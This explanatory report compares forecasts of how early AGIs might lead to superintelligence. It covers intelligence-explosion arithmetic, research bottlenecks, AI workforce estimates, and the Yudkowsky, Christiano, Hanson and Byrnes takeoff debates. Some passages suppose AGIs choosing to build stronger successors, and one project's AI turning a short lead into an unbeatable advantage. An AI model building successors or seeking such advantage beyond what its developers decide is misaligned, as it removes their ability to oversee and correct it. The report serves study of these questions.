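# From AGI to superintelligence: would early AGIs build stronger systems at once, or first do research at near-human level?

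## What would early AGIs be, and how much research could they do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do almost all intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as human experts. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at almost all of that work. Writers on AI disagree about how AGI would lead to superintelligence. In the "immediate escalation" model, early AGIs start building stronger systems at once, and AI surpasses human level within weeks or months. In the "human-level research period" model, AIs of about human ability do a great deal of research before anyone builds a much stronger system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that staff at leading AI companies already delegate core research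 tasks to teams of AI systems.

Much of the interest in a human-level period comes from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Nobody has an alignment method they can trust for a superintelligence. A common training method relies on people rating an AI's answers, and the essay *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* points out that people probably could not judge a superintelligent system's output. A period of fast research by human-level AI might produce a better method before anyone needed it.

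### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The case for a fast transition goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, that the process has to repeat, with each system designing the next.

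Unlike Good's machine, an early AGI does not start out superhuman. If it only matches human AI researchers, it can do what they did, which was to build AGI. Presumably it can also build something a little better, but Good's argument does not establish how soon. Human researchers took decades to build AGI. To build a better system in weeks, AGIs need some advantage over human researchers other than greater intelligence.

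In the feedback loop, better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. This is also called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord applies even where humans still do almost all of the work. An intelligence explosion, as the term is now used, happens when this loop speeds up AI progress so much that years of it fit into months or less. Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can use an improved model for further research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

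Forecasters often track progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A new algorithm that halves the computation a task needs therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. This estimate combines three yearly changes: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down. A feedback loop that improves only software can increase only the third factor.

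### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

An AI workforce can exceed a human one in three ways. The developer can run more copies, each of which needs computing power but no schooling or recruitment. It can also run each copy at a higher serial speed, which is how fast one AI thinks and works compared with one human, regardless of how many other copies are running. Finally, the AIs can think better, which in research includes picking the right experiment and seeing what a result implies. Early AGIs by definition have little of this last advantage, so at first they have to rely mainly on copies and speed.

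A much-used example comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study by a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. It stipulates an AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Take a company with 1,000 researchers. It would now have 30,000 AIs, and since each gets through 30 years of human work in a calendar year, together they supply 900,000 researcher-years of raw labour a year. That is 900 times what the people supplied. (The two thirties are there to pin down a definition. They are not forecasts.)

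Progress would speed up by less than 900 times, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The usual model raises the number of parallel workers to a power below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, 30 times as many copies do only 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as much research. Serial speed may escape this penalty, because a researcher who thinks 30 times faster goes through the same chain of steps, each informed by the one before, without colleagues repeating them. If so, speed keeps its full factor of 30, and the total is 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164.

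Both choices in that calculation are debatable. Forethought uses an exponent of 0.6 for parallel labour, which would give a total of about 231. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4, which would give about 385. It takes that assumption from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the whole economy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies an exponent of 1/2 to research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. None of these exponents is based on observations of large teams of AI agents doing research.

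How speed is treated affects the result even more than the exponent does. The growth equation that Ord sets out has a single term for labour and no separate term for how fast each worker thinks. Applying the square root to all 900, including speed, gives 30 instead of 164.

Forethought's own simple model gives an even lower speed-up, about 15, because it also includes the computing power that experiments need and holds it fixed. Surveys of researchers imply speed-ups between 10 and 28. Taking both into account, the study gives a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. That median is about a hundredth of the raw factor of 900, and the reduction does not yet account for how well the AIs choose what to work on.

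### The part that will not speed up

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gets at the problem from another side. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed-up *S* is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, *p* is 0.8. Speeding up the other four fifths 30-fold gives an overall gain of 4.4, and speeding them up 164-fold gives 4.9. With infinite speed, the second term vanishes and the gain is 1/0.2, or five, so no further improvement in the AIs can raise it above that. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the same formula to science as a whole, calculating that if AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 1.65 times as fast.

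Human checking could limit how much alignment research AIs do in a short time. Jan Leike, when he led alignment work at OpenAI, spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years of equivalent work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that even one thousand years a week would be a 52,000-fold speed-up, which would require AI to do about 99.998% of the work. The essay also considers a case in which AIs write whole papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human spends an hour evaluating each one. The speed-up is then at most about 100-fold, or two years of research a week. That would still be an enormous amount of research, but the limit comes entirely from the human check, which is what would let anyone trust the results.

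Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size, and Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic on this point. If plentiful AI thinking lets a team learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the slow fifth shrinks and the cap on the overall speedup rises. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones lists three things that decide how much AI accelerates a field: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law includes the first two and assumes the most restrictive case of the third, where extra output on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another.

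It is also uncertain whether *p* can reach one. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. After that, human work no longer slows progress, though training runs and experiments still take time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the output that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all. In its model, that share never quite reaches one. No one has identified which tasks in real AI research, if any, will always need humans, so it is an assumption to say either that such tasks exist or that they don't.

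### How many AI researchers could one company run?

The 30,000 AIs in the example may be a low number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the size of a possible workforce in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Its estimate for GPT-5 was about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens make up a day of human work. Human thinking speed suggests 240,000, which would imply 80 million workers. The tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length suggest 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AIs could already do.

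Chan and colleagues apply the same method to research. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. Models on a benchmark of AI research tasks produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They therefore claim that a single developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers".

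That claim assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that expert-level AI would take about as much compute to run as today's systems. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AIs might need much more. The calculation also counts all of the company's capacity for running models, most of which presumably serves paying customers now. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compute moved into capability research has to come from customer services or safety research. An eight-hour benchmark task may also be a poor guide to how many tokens a day of hard, open-ended research would use.

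Still, it is hard to get a small number. An older method that Epoch mentions divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, and gives only about 100,000 workers. That is still about ten times the total staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch puts at roughly 10,000, including non-researchers. The 900,000 researcher-years in the worked example would use less than 5% of the tokens in Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

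These estimates leave out how fast each AI works, as Epoch acknowledges. Twenty million researcher-days of work per day could come from 20 million AIs at human speed or from about 670,000 at 30 times human speed. If the 0.5 exponent applies only to the number of copies, the first workforce does about 140 times as much research as the original 1,000 researchers. The second does about 775 times as much, more than five times the output of the first, using the same number of tokens.

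### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks calculations like these extrapolate a simple exponent too far. In July 2026 he published a paper on the limits to parallelizing research, with a summary for general readers, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The standard models include diminishing returns, but in them a hundred times as many workers always speeds up progress by the same factor (ten, at an exponent of 0.5), whether the team starts with ten people or ten million. The models therefore set no limit on how fast progress can go with enough workers.

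Trammell's counterexample is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Productivity will not double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because someone has to identify an improvement, implement it and test it, probably over several rounds. There is therefore a limit on how much research effort a project can absorb at any moment. "Parallelization technology" raises that limit by providing tools for dividing work up, coordinating it and putting the results back together. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once would be one example, and Trammell cites Anthropic's teams of AI agents as another. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or the means to use them together.

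Trammell sees two separate constraints on AI research. Experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments in parallel without shortening any of them. The thinking also needs coordination, because a million AI researchers help only if they can form different plans and learn from each other's results, and copies of one model are bad at forming different plans. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. But AIs can share code, experiment logs and context with no onboarding, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together.

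After that jump, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

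Trammell does not claim to know which of these holds. He says the parameter has barely been studied, and proposes giving ever larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see where extra agents stop helping. Until someone does that, his argument supports wider error bars more than a slower forecast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that these models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour, since economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year. It seems fair to trust the exponent more for 30,000 AIs, a few times the headcount of today's frontier companies, than for 20 million.

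### Better thinking, and where the two models part

Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, produces more work of the same quality, but better thinking improves the quality, and that gain is hard to measure on the same scale. Chan and colleagues remark that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Forethought reports guesses from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, that an AI with superb coding skills but weaker research judgement would speed up software progress fivefold, and one that matches the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold.

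*TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste, roughly the skill of choosing experiments worth running, as a multiplier on the compute available for experiments. Among models since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch's index of general AI capability. The test omits some components of taste, but the results suggest that the third advantage grows as models improve instead of arriving all at once with superintelligence.

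Better thinking is also the advantage that would take AI beyond human level. A developer could add copies and speed for years and still have no single AI that outthinks a good human expert. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming large human organisations, which a big enough collective of AGIs might do even if none of them were exceptionally intelligent. In this report, an individual system must be far better than the best people to count as superintelligent, and humans or AIs would have to build it.

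The two models differ on whether early AGIs could escalate quickly, whether they would choose to, and whether the people in charge would let them. Immediate escalation requires a yes to all three, so one firm no would be enough to prolong the human-level period. To escalate quickly, the feedback loop must overcome duplication, slow experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas; the rival model needs only one of these to hold progress back for a while. An AGI might want a stronger successor, or build one because its developer asked, or it might be unwilling to create a system whose goals it could not be sure of. A company that fears its rivals may order the next model at once, while one with time to spare, or under a government's orders, may keep its AIs at human level and have them work on alignment first.

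## Why do some expect an immediate jump and others a period of human-level research?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case for an immediate jump. He argues that human abilities cover a narrow part of the possible range, that an AI could make large gains by doing AI research better than its inventors, and that it could use each gain as soon as it found one. If so, an AI would not stay at human level for long. Those who expect a period of human-level research think weaker systems will come first and make the easy gains. They also expect AI to become good at different things at different times, and they think fast copies of human-level minds could change the world before anyone built something smarter.

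### Is the human range narrow?

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a drawing he uses in lectures. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein sit close together near the left end of a line that extends far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky thinks that only small adjustments to one design separate them. The gap between either of them and a chimpanzee is much bigger.

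Many readers concluded from the drawing that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, and that an AI would get from village idiot to Einstein in almost no time. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, have been evidence against the second conclusion. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long getting from village idiot to Einstein would take.

His concession doesn't affect the claim that there is room to improve on human ability. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) lists several ways to improve on a human brain, including more neurons, higher speed, more curiosity, less interest in status, and clones that merge what each has learned.

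Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, it may be hard to reach. To judge how hard, Yudkowsky (2013) looks at evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each step up in intelligence were far harder than the one before. He also knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise steeply just past the human level. He admits that the fossil evidence is hard to quantify. It also concerns brains under natural selection, while early AGIs would be improving software that works quite differently.

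### Gains that an AI can use at once

Yudkowsky considers the return on cognitive reinvestment most important, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1.

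Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, too low to sustain a reaction. If they had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement is like the slow pile. If it can rewrite its own software or rent more computers, it can reinvest each gain right away. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer the quick route for ordinary economic reasons, since an investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour beats one that returns 100-fold in a year. (Compounded hourly, it would return more than 6,000-fold over the same year.)

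In his account, self-improvement dies out if *k* is below 1, and millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would get little more done than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Immediate escalation requires both a *k* well above 1 and fast reinvestment.

Yudkowsky thinks any self-improving AI will either get stuck without outside help or break through into an intelligence explosion, and that few will stay in between for long. If so, there would be little time for human-level research unless somebody imposed such a period. He also thinks the process could start earlier than Good supposed. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so an AI might start improving itself while still worse than people at computer science, provided it searched much more efficiently than evolution. But he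 allows that such an AI might stall, just as an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, does not become superintelligent when run repeatedly on itself.

### A jump without the feedback loop

Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on how brains learn, also expects a very fast transition, but he doesn't think it needs recursive self-improvement. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that LLMs lack it, and that someone will eventually find it. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across 100 million units. With that same design, people later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

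If Byrnes is right, very little work would separate an obscure research project from superintelligence. He guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take about one consumer gaming processor and perhaps a couple of weeks. Once the new approach did anything impressive, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, which he thinks would take between zero and two years. The upper limit is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work, and the lower limit is zero because a single training run might reach both points in the same week. He compares this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch, which took a lot of work to get to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get far beyond it.

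Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much AI research by AIs would matter. He thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the same competence will have made it excellent at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short path to superintelligence. He challenges people who expect slower progress to name a bottleneck that would let a new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

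That is easy to answer for LLMs, because their progress depends heavily on data and computing power. Byrnes replies that brain-like AI would not have this dependence, but nobody can test his claim because nobody has built such an AI. His forecast also relies on LLMs never reaching superintelligence, which he asserts without defending. He expected LLMs to remain useful to researchers, as search engines and programming tools are, but unable to work as researchers themselves. Chan and colleagues report that core research tasks are being delegated to AI, which already fits this prediction poorly.

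His description of LLMs could even support the other model. He says they gain powerful abilities quickly by imitating human text, and that this method has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. If LLMs do become AGI, such a ceiling would be a reason to expect them to spend some time near human level. Training on problems with checkable answers may take them past the ceiling in mathematics and coding, but many research decisions don't have checkable answers.

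### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, succeeded Robin Hanson (discussed below) as Yudkowsky's main opponent in the argument over "takeoff", the transition to AI far beyond human ability. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

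Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many teams are trying to build an incredibly powerful AI, one of them should manage a slightly worse AI first, and it should be almost as useful. He expects AI that makes the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100%, probably years earlier.

The same reasoning applies to the advantages that AIs have over people, such as speed and large numbers of copies. Developers can use these before their systems reach human-level intelligence, to make up for whatever the systems are bad at. By the time AGI arrives, much of the benefit would already be part of the existing rate of progress, and going further would take new research.

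Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse versions of a technology come first but denies that they are almost as useful. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was nearly self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built gliders before their powered Flyer, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

Both sides keep returning to the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have never come close to building a nuclear plant. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for usefulness, so usefulness could leap when evolution happened on the right change. AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expects their progress to be smoother. Yudkowsky replies that the leap still shows that a fairly small change to a brain design can open up a huge range of new abilities, whatever the search selected for. Richard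 Ngo reviewed Christiano's answer critically in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and came away only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

Christiano's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than it sounds. Scott Alexander's account of their debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. His argument is also mostly about what happens before AGI. Even if weaker AIs had already transformed the economy, AGIs could still build a superintelligence within months. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore makes a human-level research period more likely but does not guarantee one.

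Each man has some evidence in his favor so far. Yudkowsky won a bet with Christiano about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano correctly expected AI to attract large revenues and investment well before AGI.

### Hanson's emulated brains

The economist Robin Hanson made the older case for gradual change. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, or "ems", which are scanned human brains running on computers. An em would be exactly as intelligent as the person it came from, so the scenario shows what copies and speed could do without greater intelligence.

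Human-level AGIs could do a lot. Yudkowsky summarises a 1998 paper in which Hanson modelled an economy where anyone with enough computers can create skilled workers. The economy doubles in a matter of months, though no mind in it is smarter than today's people. In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, minds experience a very long time in a short calendar period. A mind running at 30 times human speed, the figure in Forethought's example, would do 60 years of thinking in two calendar years, and one running at 1,000 times human speed would do 2,000 years of thinking.

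This is about the most hopeful version of a human-level research period. The researchers would have lifetimes to work on alignment during what people outside would see as a couple of hectic years. But ems could spend those lifetimes designing a smarter mind instead. Fast thinking speeds up both projects, so it gives alignment no advantage unless someone decides which project comes first.

Yudkowsky complains that Hanson's model excludes smarter-than-human minds from the start, and that this biases the result in a predictable direction. Hanson answers that every model has to omit important factors, and that omitting them does not mean he thinks they are negligible. Yudkowsky accepts this but still thinks the result is biased.

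They also disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky imagined a leading AI turning a seven-day head start into an unbeatable advantage. Hanson expected AI projects to trade improvements so freely that none could gain a large lead. Yudkowsky moved some way towards Hanson's view because chess programs had improved faster once open-source developers shared their algorithms.

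Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain scanning, which Alexander thinks has made Hanson's scenario less relevant. Hanson's figures for copying and speed could still apply to LLM-based AGIs, but his assumption that intelligence stays fixed is harder to apply. An em would be difficult to improve because nobody understands how the emulated brain works, whereas AI developers modify and retrain their models all the time.

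### A climb in stages

Some models fall between these positions, with AI passing through the human level fairly quickly but in recognisable stages. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes one by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. On this model, nearly human-level AI would do most of its research before AGI, during the three years when AIs could do a growing share of the work.

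*AI 2027* divides the climb according to what AI can do inside an AI company:

- A superhuman coder handles the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, only faster and in many copies. The scenario's authors expect it to make AI progress five times as fast.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all the intellectual work of AI research as well as the best people, for a 25-fold speed-up.
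- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at that research than any human, and progress runs 250 times as fast.
- Superintelligence, which is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work, brings the figure to 2,000.

The central estimate for the whole climb, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, was about a year. At a 25-fold speed-up, a month brings about two years of progress at the ordinary human pace, and at 250-fold almost 21 years. The forecast can therefore assume that each stage would take human researchers years or decades and still be finished quickly. All of these multipliers are rough judgement calls. For an AI on a par with the best researchers, the figure here is 25, but Forethought took a guess of 417 from the same project.

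*AI 2027* includes something like a very short period of human-level research on the way to superintelligence. For a few months, AIs about as good as the best human researchers do years' worth of work. In this model, they spend much of that time building their successors, which brings the period to an end.

Byrnes compares his forecast with that of *AI 2027* using a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system. *AI 2027* assumes that the difficulty is high and rising, but that the AI workforce grows even faster and puts in millions of person-years of research. Byrnes assumes that the difficulty is low enough for 30 person-years or fewer to suffice. Both predict a transition lasting months or a little more. In *AI 2027*, progress would slow if there were less computing power to run the AI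 researchers. Having fewer of them would make little difference to Byrnes's forecast, because a small group of people could do the work.

### Superhuman at mathematics, weak at judgement

Suppose an AI is better than any human at mathematics and coding but poor at deciding which research is worth doing. It has no obvious place on Yudkowsky's line, because it would be to the right of Einstein in mathematics but to the left of a competent graduate student in directing research. Real systems have already proved hard to place on a single scale. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI predicted the structure of proteins on its way to superintelligence, shortly before it built its own nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2 became good enough at predicting protein structure to start replacing other methods, but it can do little else.

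The lopsided AI is a problem for the view that escalation would be immediate, because it could write and run experiments quickly but people would still have to choose them. Bad choices waste computing power however good the code is. This AI is roughly the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, which brings a fivefold speed-up. How long it stays at that stage depends on how quickly its judgement improves. *TasteVal* found that skill at choosing experiments improves with general capability, which suggests that the delay could be short.

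The same AI is also a problem for the human-level model. If judgement is the last ability to arrive, the first system that has it will already be far above human level in mathematics, coding and speed, so the first AGI would also be a partly superhuman researcher. The longer judgement takes to arrive, the more time the other abilities have to improve, and the bigger the jump will be. Uneven progress can therefore delay AGI for years without leading to a long period of human-level AGI afterwards.

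Weak judgement may hinder alignment research more than it hinders building stronger systems. Byrnes expects that once the brain-like AIs he envisions could contribute meaningfully to alignment research, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. Inventing it would take a bit more trial and error, while alignment would take difficult conceptual work and the ability to foresee new problems. Such AIs do not exist yet, but the worry applies to LLMs as well. A developer can measure whether a change made a model more capable, but it is harder to test in advance whether an alignment idea will still work on a much smarter system, so alignment depends more on judgement.

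### What would tell the models apart?

Christiano's test, whether the economy doubles over four years before it doubles over one, is precise. But *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people rely too much on economic growth to track AI. Large advances can fail to show up in growth because regulation and slow adoption keep new abilities out of the economy. Yudkowsky's example is that once scientists can design a vaccine in a day, designing it in an hour changes little, because approval takes most of the time. A gradual climb can also count as fast under this test. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the economy has no time for a four-year doubling first, even if each AI system is only slightly better than the last.

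Measuring how much research it takes to get from one level of ability to the next would be more useful. Byrnes's upper limit of 30 person-years and the millions in *AI 2027* differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so even rough records from inside an AI company could be enough to distinguish them. If AIs had replaced every human researcher and then put in hundreds of thousands of researcher-years for a modest improvement, that would be strong evidence for a period of human-level research. Strong evidence for an immediate jump would be a single training run that took a system from mediocre to superhuman research judgement.

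*AI 2027* should be partly testable sooner, because it predicts that AI progress will be about five times as fast once AI can do all the coding, before its judgement matches that of the best researchers. If companies had superhuman coders and progress had barely sped up, the later multipliers would look too high as well. Byrnes's forecast offers no such early check, because he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. Slow and steady progress in LLMs would therefore not count against him, though LLMs that did autonomous research at human level would.

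## When does AI research done by AIs speed itself up?

Replacing a company's human researchers with a bigger and faster AI workforce would raise the pace of progress once. Whether the pace then keeps rising depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement also uses up a fairly easy idea, which makes the next one harder to find. In a simple model from economics, progress accelerates if the first effect is strong enough to outweigh the second. Below that threshold, the initial burst fades.

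### One AGI writing papers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the threshold with a toy example. One AGI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the compute needed to run an AGI. The same hardware can then run two AGIs. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and four AGIs need 4.5 months to write eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows down.

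Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the first three need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month. Because each takes three quarters as long as the last, the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this model implies that the AGIs would become infinitely efficient eight months after they started.

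Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so it can keep up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### Jones's equation

The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published a model of economic growth in 1995. Economists call it "semi-endogenous": growth comes from research, but it can continue only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Applied to AI software, its central equation is

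dA/dt = δ × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here *A* is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *a* is the stepping-on-toes penalty for parallel work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^a × A^(−b)

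With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If *b* is 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter.

After full automation the workforce is no longer fixed. A company with a constant stock of computing power, *C*, can run more AI researchers whenever its software becomes more efficient, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives

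growth rate = δ × C^a × A^(a−b)

Only *A* changes now. As software improves, growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller. The condition for speeding up is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = *a*/*b*. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The toy example has no penalty for parallel work, so *a* is 1, and *r* is about 0.63 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

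In this report, *r* always means the ratio *a*/*b*. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + *a* − *b*. Acceleration starts at 1 on either definition, but the values differ everywhere else. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### Acceleration and fizzle, worked through

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^0.2, about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. The pace becomes ten times higher after efficiency has doubled 16.6 times, a 100,000-fold improvement. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all 16.6 take about 7.0*T* months. With a first doubling of one month, AI research would be ten times as fast seven months from the start.

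The same equation reaches infinity at about 7.7*T*, so it must stop holding before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to be real. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which can describe the early spread of a population very well even though crowding eventually stops the growth.

If *b* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. After five doublings, which take about 6.7*T*, the pace has halved. But those five doublings are a 32-fold improvement, and if the first takes one month, the AGIs would complete all five in less than seven months. Forethought works through a similar case, with *r* at 0.7 and no penalty for parallel work, and finds a roughly 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including extra hardware. That gain would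 start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

A value of *r* below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process, but it is not enough to keep AI near human level for long. Progress would also have to start slowly, or something outside the equation would have to slow it down.

### What past progress implies about r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AIs replace anyone, because the equation also applies to human labour. Software efficiency grows at a steady rate if growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency grew by 30% a year while the number of researchers grew by 20%, *r* would be about 1.5.

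The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort, Epoch estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought sets this beside estimates for other kinds of software and for hardware:

| Field | Estimate of r |
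|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware, long run | about 7 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but the evidence is weakest for the high ones. The figure for algorithms in general compares a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a very loose measure of research effort. The hardware figures count all research spending, including equipment, and Eth and Davidson think they may be too high.

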